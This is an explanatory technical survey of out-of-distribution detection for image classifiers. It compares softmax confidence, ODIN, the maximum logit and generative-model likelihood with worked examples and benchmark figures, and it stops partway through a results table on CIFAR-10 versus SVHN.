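# Softmax confidence and generative likelihood as out-of-distribution detectors for images

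## The two detectors and how they are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. For images, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It can only answer with a class from that list, so a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle, given a photograph of a house number, still returns "truck" or "bird" with a probability attached, and the user cannot tell from that output that the picture shows neither.

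Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, call this failing silently. Their example is a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence when it should pass the patient to a doctor. The worry predates deep learning. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, applied novelty detection to monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Bishop wrote that industry held back from neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and he named novel inputs as an important potential source of errors.

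A detector computes a single number for each input, the outlier score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A person or a slower system can then take over. Researchers have based this score on either the probabilities that the classifier already produces or the likelihood that a separate generative model of the images assigns to the input.

### Maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits a₁, …, a_K into probabilities that sum to one:

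p(y = k | x) = exp(a_k) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)]

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability in a classifier's softmax output, the maximum over k of p(y = k | x). For three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 23.80. The probabilities are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the MSP is 0.844. A detector that flags every input with an MSP below 0.9 would flag this one. The MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 give the same result. The exponential makes the MSP sensitive to these differences, and raising the top logit from 3 to 4 raises the MSP to 0.936. The score requires no extra computation because any softmax classifier already computes it.

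A rule of the same form already existed for another purpose. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes the "reject option": classify the input if the largest class probability reaches a threshold, otherwise decline. The inputs he had in mind lie where classes overlap, such as a scan that looks partly like a tumour and partly like healthy tissue. Ambiguity of that kind differs from novelty, as Bayes' theorem makes plain:

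p(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / p(x)

Suppose two classes are equally common and an input has density 0.2 under one and 0.05 under the other. The class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Now take an input a thousand times rarer under both, with densities 0.0002 and 0.00005. The class probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, because the factor of a thousand cancels. So even exactly correct class probabilities would not measure how unusual an input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel's case for the MSP is therefore empirical. They found that outliers tend to get lower values than correctly classified test images.

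### Likelihood, and Bishop's argument for it

The likelihood detector uses the quantity that cancels, p(x). A developer fits a generative model to the in-distribution images by maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training images. The outlier score is then −log p(x). *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the usual way to set the threshold. The developer chooses a density λ such that the region where the density is above λ holds a fixed share of the probability, say 95%, and treats everything below λ as an outlier.

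Why should low density indicate novelty? Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the intuition: where the density is low, the classifier probably had too few training examples to learn a reliable answer. Bishop's argument from 1994 is more exact. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restate it as a decision between two sources. Let a share α of incoming inputs be novel, with density p_out(x), and let the rest have density p_in(x). By Bayes' theorem an input is more probably novel than familiar when

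α · p_out(x) > (1 − α) · p_in(x)

Nobody knows p_out beforehand. Bishop assumed that it is uniform, some constant c over a region of the input space and zero elsewhere. Inside that region the condition becomes

p_in(x) < α · c / (1 − α)

which is a threshold on the in-distribution density and nothing else. The novel inputs have dropped out of the rule except through a constant. Järve and colleagues carry the argument one step further. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) catches the most outliers at every rate of false alarms. With p_out constant, ranking inputs by that ratio is the same as ranking them by low p_in. Under Bishop's assumption, then, no other score can rank better.

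The argument depends heavily on the assumption that outliers are uniform over the space of all pixel values. A uniform draw from that space looks like television static, whereas the outliers in actual tests are photographs or drawings. A deeper problem, which Le Lan and Dinh work out, is that density depends on how the data are encoded. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1, and store z = x² instead. The density of z is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.5 at x = 1. The information is the same, but one point now has ten times the density of the other. Under weak conditions, some invertible re-encoding makes any distribution uniform, and in that encoding density cannot rank the data. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a density model without any error could fail as a detector.

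Järve and colleagues accept that the method depends on the chosen representation, and see this as a reason to look for a better one than pixels. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also suggests that Bishop's early success may have been a coincidence or a result of his model's low-dimensional features, whereas a small colour image has thousands of dimensions.

### Four ways to compute log p(x)

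PixelCNN++, which Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, introduced, treats an image as a sequence of pixels and writes its probability as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For each pixel, the network takes in the pixels above and to the left and outputs a distribution over the pixel's possible values. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual values under these distributions. Each colour channel has 256 possible values, and the model assigns a probability to each, so p(x) is a true probability here.

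Glow is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible layers that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, give z a simple Gaussian density and recover the density of the image by the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image. For a general network it would take a great deal of computation, so the design uses layers that make it easy to compute. Many of these layers have a triangular matrix of derivatives, whose determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The resulting density is exact, but it is defined over continuous values, so training adds a little uniform noise to the whole-number pixel values.

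A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden code z. Its p(x) is an average over all possible codes, which *PixelVAE++* (2019) calls intractable when the latent variables are many. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes likely codes q(z | x) for the given image, and the model computes a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q [ log p(x | z) − log( q(z | x) / p(z) ) ]

The first term is high when the code reproduces the image well, and the second subtracts a penalty for codes that deviate from the prior p(z). A detector uses the bound in place of log p(x). The gap between the bound and log p(x) can differ from image to image, so ranking images by the bound may not give the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

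Diffusion models learn to remove noise by predicting the Gaussian noise mixed into their training data at random strengths. The squared prediction error, averaged over the strengths and combined with minor end terms, again gives a lower bound on log p(x). Alternatively, a probability-flow calculation estimates log p(x) itself. It uses a differential equation, defined by the trained network, that carries an input along a smooth, deterministic path to a point in a Gaussian. Adding up the change in volume along the path and the log-density at its end gives log p(x), much as in Glow but in continuous time. The calculation relies on a numerical solver and a randomised estimate, so the result is approximate, to a chosen accuracy. Järve and colleagues applied it to the internal features of a classifier, but the same mathematics applies to pixels.

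### Bits per dimension

The likelihood of a whole image is an absurdly small number, and it shrinks as images grow. Papers therefore report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

Kingma and Dhariwal reported 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That is 10,291 bits per image, or a natural log-likelihood of about −7,133. PixelCNN++ reached 2.92 bits per dimension, or 8,970 bits per image. A model that gave all 256 values of every channel the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension. A lower score means the image is more likely under the model, so bits per dimension can be used directly as an outlier score.

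A small difference in bits per dimension is a large difference in likelihood. A difference of 0.01 amounts to about 31 bits over the image, which makes one image nearly two billion times as likely as the other. For models that output densities, the figure also depends on the units of the pixels. Dividing pixel values by 256 raises the log-density by eight bits per dimension, so the conversion to bits per dimension must add those eight bits back. This correction is the same for every image, so it does not change their ranking.

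### How a test scores a detector

A test takes a benchmark pair. In "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" the model trains on CIFAR-10, and the detector then scores the held-out CIFAR-10 test images together with images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A good detector gives the SVHN images the higher outlier scores. Six invented images are enough to show how the usual metrics work:

| Image | MSP | Bits per dimension |
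|---|---|---|
| In-distribution A | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| In-distribution B | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| In-distribution C | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| Outlier D | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| Outlier E | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Outlier F | 0.45 | 2.1 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution image. The table has nine such pairs. The outlier has the higher outlier score under MSP in eight of them (all except D against C), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The outlier is the less likely image under bits per dimension in only one pair, D against A, so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11.

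A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so 0.11 means the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the rule would give 0.89, but one would have to know in advance that these outliers require it. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a reversal in models trained on CIFAR-10, which assign higher likelihood to SVHN images than to their own training images.

FPR95 is the share of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. With only three in-distribution images, the threshold has to accept all three. For MSP, that means accepting every image that scores 0.70 or higher, which includes one of the three outliers, D. For bits per dimension, it means accepting every image that scores 3.9 or lower, which includes all three outliers. FPR95 is closer than AUROC to what an operator would experience, because a deployed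 detector runs at one threshold.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the proportion of outliers among the test images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. In the MSP ranking, starting from the most suspicious image, the precision is 1 at F, 1 at E and 3/4 at D, because C, an in-distribution image, comes before D. The average of these three values, a common estimate of the AUPR, is 0.92. Replacing each in-distribution image with ten copies puts ten false alarms before D, which lowers the precision there to 3/13 and the average to 0.74, while AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

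Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of positives, so they print that baseline beside each result. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, the baseline was 33% with the in-distribution images as the positive class and 67% with the outliers. An AUPR of 70% could therefore be far above chance or barely above it, depending on which group is treated as positive, whereas AUROC is the same either way.

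None of these metrics is enough to determine whether a detector is usable when outliers are rare. Suppose FPR95 is 20% and one input in a thousand is an outlier. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 80 of the 100 outliers but also flags 4,995 ordinary images, so fewer than 2% of the images it flags are outliers.

### Datasets and labels

The same few datasets recur throughout the literature:

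| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing in the same grey 28 × 28 format |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and number of images, with 100 classes |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels |
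| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes; work on generative models often shrinks them to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels |

Some pairs of training and outlier datasets are much harder to tell apart than others. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that runs many detectors in one code base, separates near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in what the images show, from far-OOD sets, which also differ visibly in style. For CIFAR-10, it counts CIFAR-100 as near and MNIST as far. The boundary takes some judgement. Fashion-MNIST is classed as near-OOD for MNIST because the backgrounds are alike, even though one shows clothing and the other digits. Outlier sets can also contain images of the training classes, so the group removed 1,207 such images from TinyImageNet, another near-OOD set for CIFAR-10. They also report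 that one method's results usually vary a lot between outlier sets, so a ranking of detectors holds only for the dataset pairs tested.

A classifier trains on images with class labels, while a generative model usually trains on images alone. Salimans and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ with labels, but this brought no gain in likelihood: it scored 2.94 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 without labels. In most comparisons, though, only the classifier has labels, so when the MSP beats likelihood, one cannot tell from the AUROC alone whether the advantage comes from the score or from the labels used in training.

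For image classification, Yang and colleagues define "distribution" as the distribution of labels, so an image is OOD if its class is missing from the training list. A badly lit photograph of a known class is therefore still in-distribution. A density model trained without labels does not have this list and must model all 3,072 values of the image, including those irrelevant to its class, whereas a classifier can ignore anything that does not help distinguish its classes.

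## The softmax baseline: what it detected and why confidence misleads

Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their paper in 2016 and published it in 2017. They took ordinary classifiers, which had not been trained to detect outliers, and measured how well the MSP alone separated test images from out-of-distribution ones. Their MNIST classifier was a small fully connected network with three layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they each time trained a 40-layer wide residual network, a convolutional design, for 50 passes through the data. The MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks misclassified 1.69%, 4.96% and 20.7% of their test images, respectively.

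The outliers for the two colour networks were random Gaussian noise and photographs from SUN, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene. The outliers for the MNIST network were handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of noise. The table's last column gives the average MSP on the outliers.

| Benchmark pair | AUROC | Mean MSP of the outliers |
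|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SUN | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 vs Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 vs SUN | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 vs Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST vs Omniglot | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST vs notMNIST | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST vs grey CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 87% |
| MNIST vs Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST vs uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |

Every AUROC is far above 0.5, which surprised researchers, who had mostly dismissed softmax probabilities. Counterintuitively, for the CIFAR-100 network, pure noise was harder to detect than photographs of real scenes.

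These figures are probably too high because the tests seem to have left out misclassified in-distribution images. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the in-distribution set once as all test images and once as only the correctly classified ones, and their chance levels for the AUPR fit the second description. Against SUN, in-distribution images make up 33% of the CIFAR-10 test but 27% of the CIFAR-100 test, although both test sets hold 10,000 images. The CIFAR-100 test therefore seems to omit the fifth of images that the network got wrong, which have low MSPs. If those images ranked against the SUN scenes no better than chance, the AUROC over the whole test set would be 0.793 × 0.91 + 0.207 × 0.5, or about 0.83. That estimate is pessimistic, since the misclassified images had a mean MSP of 66% against 56% for the scenes, but 0.91 is likely too high for a detector that has to handle every image.

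The MNIST figures also vary with training. In a second experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained another network of the same size with an attached decoder that reconstructs the input. The MSP then scored 0.87 on notMNIST, 0.98 on grey CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on Gaussian noise, so differences of two or three points in the table mean little. They added the decoder for another detector, the abnormality module, which uses the classifier's internal activations and the reconstruction error. They trained this module to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00, after rounding, on all five MNIST pairs. The result on Gaussian noise is less impressive because the training distortions included it, but the module was not trained on printed letters. The network's layers evidently contained information about novelty that is missing from the MSP.

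### A good ranking with useless values

The MNIST network's mean confidence on Gaussian noise was 91%, even though noise contains no digit and no prediction could be right. Confidence still separated the noise from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

Both figures can be correct because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every real digit gets an MSP of 0.999 and every noise image gets 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 then separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUROC is 1. But someone who reads 0.91 as a 91% chance of a correct answer is wrong about every noise image. Raising all the MSPs to the tenth power would turn 0.91 into 0.39 and leave the AUROC unchanged.

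Outliers can easily receive a high MSP. With ten classes, a top logit that leads each of the other nine by 4.5 gives an MSP of 0.91, and training on images with a single correct label rewards much larger leads. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the softmax as a smooth approximation of a function that picks the largest entry, so nearly even probabilities are rare even for meaningless inputs.

The threshold therefore has to be based on the scores of in-distribution images, not on the apparent meaning of a number like 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted most of the notMNIST letters as in-distribution, since their mean MSP was 92%. Each network also needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.8 would be low for MNIST digits and high for many CIFAR-100 photographs.

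### A constant added to every logit

Some failures of the MSP come from its formula, so training cannot remove them. The MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it is the same for an input with logits (5, 1, 0) as for one with logits (1, −3, −4), where each logit is 4 lower. The exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1.00 for the first input, and 2.72, 0.050 and 0.018 for the second. The MSP is the largest exponential divided by their sum, which is about 0.976 in both cases.

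The earlier example of an input a thousand times rarer under both classes illustrates this. If a classifier's logits were the logarithms of p(x | k) P(k), every logit for that input would be lower by ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the MSP would not change. The input's rarity would appear only as a shift common to all the logits, which the softmax removes.

The shared level may not carry such evidence in a real classifier. Ordinary training minimizes a loss computed from the softmax, and that loss also stays the same when all the logits of an image rise by the same amount. So the training objective does not make the level track how common an image is, though the level may do so as a side effect.

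### Ambiguous images of known classes

A low MSP can also come from overlap between known classes, the case Bishop's reject option was meant for, as with a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. The MSP mixes this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, with uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, called epistemic.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results provide some evidence of this, because they also used the MSP to predict which test images a network would misclassify, with AUROCs of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. A score that detects errors on familiar images can't be measuring only novelty. That may not matter to an operator who wants to send both novel images and likely errors to a human.

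How much the mixing harms detection depends on how many ambiguous images the data contain. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) discusses an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, who generated digits lying between MNIST classes, gave them conflicting labels and added them to ordinary MNIST. With Fashion-MNIST as the outliers, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.84. Pearce and colleagues got about 0.94 with ordinary MNIST, although on their own network. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that softmax entropy, which is closely related to the MSP but uses all the class probabilities, is inherently unsuited to measuring epistemic uncertainty. That wording seems too strong, because the ambiguous digits lowered the AUROC but left it far better than guessing.

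Findings on softmax confidence still conflict. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) reports a study in which softmax entropy took arbitrary values on outliers, as well as the more favourable findings of Pearce and colleagues. It accepts softmax confidence for applications without high risk.

### Arbitrary confidence far from the data

The best-known theoretical criticism of the MSP concerns inputs far from the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough α brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

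The theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine, which means that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the logits are a linear function plus a constant within each. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, satisfy this, and so do those with convolutions, residual connections and max or average pooling.
- Within a region, no two classes may have identical linear parts. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.
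- The input space must be unbounded, so that α can grow without limit.

The proof follows the points αx along a straight line from the origin through x. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line cannot return to a region it has left, and beyond some α it stays in a single region. There, the logit of each class is α times a fixed slope plus a constant, so the lead of the class with the largest slope grows linearly with α. With slopes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and no constants, the MSP is 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

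Images don't meet the third condition. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image of medium brightness can only double before it saturates. Hein and colleagues state this, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats it. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. Most of the results were no longer valid images. But after they projected the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the noise images still had a confidence above 95% on each of the four training datasets. At a factor of 8.1, the projection sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness, so the resulting images are valid but strange.

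The MSP does worse when inputs are deliberately chosen to fool it. Hein and colleagues started from noise and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 to raise the confidence. The average MSP rose to 1.000, and the AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.035, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. An adversary who can choose the pixels can therefore defeat the MSP whether or not the theorem applies.

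The theorem explains much less about outliers that nobody has optimized, and the best evidence for this is the remedy tested in the same paper. Hein and colleagues trained networks to output even probabilities on noise images and on the most confidently classified variant near each one. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against the optimized noise from 0.035 to 0.999. It also raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.850 to 0.981, but the AUROC went from 0.872 to 0.858 against photographs of classrooms and from 0.858 to 0.859 against a subset of ImageNet. Reducing overconfidence on noise therefore barely changed the detection of classroom and ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the MSP misses them for some other reason. Consistent with the theorem, the retrained CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, though at a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1.

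### Why the MSP works at all

Pearce and colleagues collected published results for softmax confidence and found AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99, where chance is 0.5. Purpose-built uncertainty methods typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Softmax confidence performs this well even though its formula discards the shared level, does not separate ambiguity from novelty, and can extrapolate to certainty. They give two reasons for this performance, both about the last layer of a trained network.

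The last layer takes a vector of activations z and computes a logit for each class k. The logit is the dot product of z and the class's weight vector w_k, which equals the length of w_k times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. In the networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the weight vectors had similar lengths and their directions were nearly evenly spread, with a cosine of about −1/(K − 1) between any two of the K vectors. For three classes, that is an angle of 120 degrees. The activations of training images formed tight clusters along the weight vector of their own class. Pearce and colleagues proved that this arrangement minimizes the training loss under certain assumptions. It also leaves a large region between the clusters where no class dominates, and an outlier whose activations fall there gets a low MSP.

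One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters by freezing that layer of a small network in various configurations and training the rest on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every configuration, but only the evenly spread and the freely trained weights gave high AUROCs with Fashion-MNIST as the out-of-distribution data.

The arrangement only helps if outliers do land between the clusters, and the second reason explains why they often do. A deep classifier acts as a filter that keeps the features useful for telling its classes apart. A foreign image contains few of these features, so z tends to be short, and those it does contain appear in unfamiliar combinations, so z points away from every class vector. Pearce and colleagues condense both effects into a rough formula:

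MSP ≈ 1 / [1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))]

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, scaled to include the length of the weight vectors, and θ is the angle between z and the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, a training-like image with ‖z‖ = 10 and cos θ = 1 has an MSP of 0.9999. Halving ‖z‖ lowers the MSP to 0.966, and also reducing cos θ to 0.6 lowers it to 0.80.

They checked the filter idea by sampling images at random. They shrank MNIST to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on it, and drew 2²⁷ random patterns, about 134 million, from the space of possible images. The patterns that received the highest confidence for each class looked noisy but contained recognizable traces of the digit.

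The formula also shows how this account is consistent with the theorem. Multiplying an image by α lengthens z by roughly the same factor, so the confidence rises, as Hein and colleagues proved. In a plot with two input dimensions, moving outwards is the obvious way to make an outlier, and such plots contributed a lot to the belief that the MSP must fail. Unlike a brightened training image, a photograph from another dataset usually makes z shorter.

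Pearce and colleagues then asked where the remaining errors come from. They trained a standard residual network on each of five datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and used the other four as outliers. The MSP averaged 0.877 and softmax entropy 0.884. Fitting a probability density to the vectors z of the training images and flagging inputs with low density raised the average to 0.926. The 4.2-point gain over entropy reflects outliers that lay away from the training clusters but in a region where the softmax is confident, or where ambiguous training images had narrowed the region of low confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlap, meaning that the network maps an outlier and a training image to the same place. On CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for 17.5 points and the other causes for 2.0.

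That division assumes the fitted density is accurate, and any error in it counts as overlap. Even so, the proportions on CIFAR-100 are lopsided enough to matter for anyone hoping to repair the MSP, because two images with the same z have the same logits, and no function of the logits can separate them. Pearce and colleagues also point out that their results cover only unrelated datasets with little ambiguity and no adversary.

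### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the pixels

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) kept the trained classifier and changed how they computed the score. Their method, ODIN, has two parts.

The first part divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. The predicted class stays the same, but the ranking of images can change. With three classes, dog, cat and truck, a photograph of a dog might have logits (8, 6, 0), because dogs resemble cats, and an outlier might have logits (4, 1, 1). At the usual T = 1, the dog has an MSP of 0.880 and the outlier 0.909, so the detector wrongly ranks the outlier as more likely to be in-distribution. At T = 100, the values are 0.3444 and 0.3400, and the order is correct.

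This happens because the ordinary MSP depends almost entirely on the top class's closest rival. At a high temperature the exponentials become nearly linear, so MSP ranks images almost by the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5 for the dog and 3 for the outlier. Liang and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10 networks, real images tend to have a larger average gap, and their lower logits are more spread out because some classes are similar and others are not. Temperature scaling therefore partly fixes the confusion of outliers with ambiguous images. But the shared constant still cancels, and the theorem still holds because a lead that grows without limit eventually outgrows any fixed T.

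The second part changes the image itself. ODIN computes the gradient of the log of the softmax score with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

where S(x; T) is the highest class probability at temperature T. An adversarial attack uses the same kind of step to lower the score of the correct class. To a first approximation, the step raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images, even among images with equal softmax scores, so the step lifts them further and widens the gap. The gradient depends on the whole network and not just on z, which means that this part of ODIN could in principle separate images whose logits coincide.

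The effect varies widely with the network and the pair of datasets. DenseNet and Wide ResNet in the table are convolutional networks. Liang and colleagues created CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 by randomly splitting the classes of CIFAR-100.

| Network | Benchmark pair | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet (cropped) | 34.7% | 4.3% | 0.953 | 0.991 |
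| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet (cropped) | 38.9% | 23.4% | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet (shrunk) | 82.2% | 44.3% | 0.704 | 0.907 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 vs Gaussian noise | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.843 | 0.985 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-80 vs CIFAR-20 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 0.766 | 0.778 |

ODIN's headline result, a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, came from one network. The other network improved much less on the same images. ODIN barely helped on CIFAR-80 vs CIFAR-20, where the outliers differ from the training images only in their classes.

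The noise row shows that a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and a very poor FPR95. The MSP detector had an AUROC of 0.843 but accepted 99.2% of the noise images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 photographs. Nearly all the noise must have scored above the least confident 5% of the photographs and below most of the rest.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings, temperature and ε, using examples of the outliers. For each outlier dataset, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. The comparison favours ODIN, because MSP needed no tuning and in deployment nobody has 1,000 samples of the outliers the detector will meet. Liang and colleagues say that the choice of tuning outliers appears to matter little. Temperature, at least, is easy to set, because all values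 above 100 perform about the same. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that the original procedure yields a different ε for every outlier set in the benchmark, and modifies the search so that it uses no outliers.

The two parts also require different access to the classifier. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) classes temperature scaling as a black-box method, because it uses only the network's outputs, and input perturbation as grey-box, because it needs the parameters to compute gradients. A customer who rents a classifier through an online service can usually apply only temperature scaling. Perturbation also requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

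### The maximum logit

A simpler fix is to use the largest logit as the confidence, without applying the softmax, and flag images where it is low. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) have the same MSP because they differ only by a constant, but their maximum logits are 5 and 1. The energy score, which combines all the logits, also preserves this difference.

The maximum logit also treats ambiguity differently from the MSP. An image with logits (5, 5, 0) has an MSP of 0.50, so an MSP detector flags it as doubtful. Its maximum logit is 5, the same as for an image with logits (5, 0, 0), so strong evidence for two similar classes no longer counts as a sign of novelty. This should matter most for classifiers with many closely related classes, such as dog breeds. However, the maximum logit is a poorer guide to misclassification than the MSP, since the network may well have picked the wrong one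 of the two classes.

The largest-logit detector has no temperature or ε to set, only a threshold. It needs the raw logits because class probabilities determine only the differences between logits. Those differences are enough to apply any temperature, but not to recover the largest logit. The score also offers no protection along the rays of the ReLU theorem, because the largest logit grows without limit as α increases if any class's logit has a positive slope.

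How much the maximum logit adds depends on whether the logits' shared level varies with novelty, and Pearce and colleagues' account gives a reason to doubt that it does. If the weight vectors are spread perfectly evenly and there are no bias terms, the vectors sum to zero, so every image's logits do too. Such a network could not produce logits of (5, 1, 0) or (1, −3, −4). The average gap between the top logit and the others would be a fixed multiple of the top logit, so the maximum logit would rank images exactly as the softmax does in the limit of high temperature. Real networks only approximate this, and less closely when there are many classes, because related classes share features and their weight vectors point in similar directions.

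## CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: house numbers rated likelier than the training images

The softmax discards the factor p(x) that all classes share, and a generative model estimates exactly that factor. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, however, the estimate ranks the two datasets in the wrong order. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, small enough to fit on one graphics processor, and computed its average bits per dimension on several kinds of image:

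| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training split | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test split | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test split | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The SVHN images average 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 pixel values that is about 3,300 bits, so the model, which was trained on CIFAR-10, assigns a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole SVHN histogram lies at higher likelihoods, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. The model is smaller than the full-size Glow but scores only 0.11 bits per dimension worse on CIFAR-10, so its size does not explain the gap either.

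The same reversal appeared in a VAE and in a PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++. Glow models trained on CelebA or ImageNet also gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than their own training images. But the reversal occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as a detector should.

Three other papers report the AUROC for this pair: *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018), *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). ResFlow in the table is a normalizing flow with a different design from Glow's.

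| Source | Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.075 | – |
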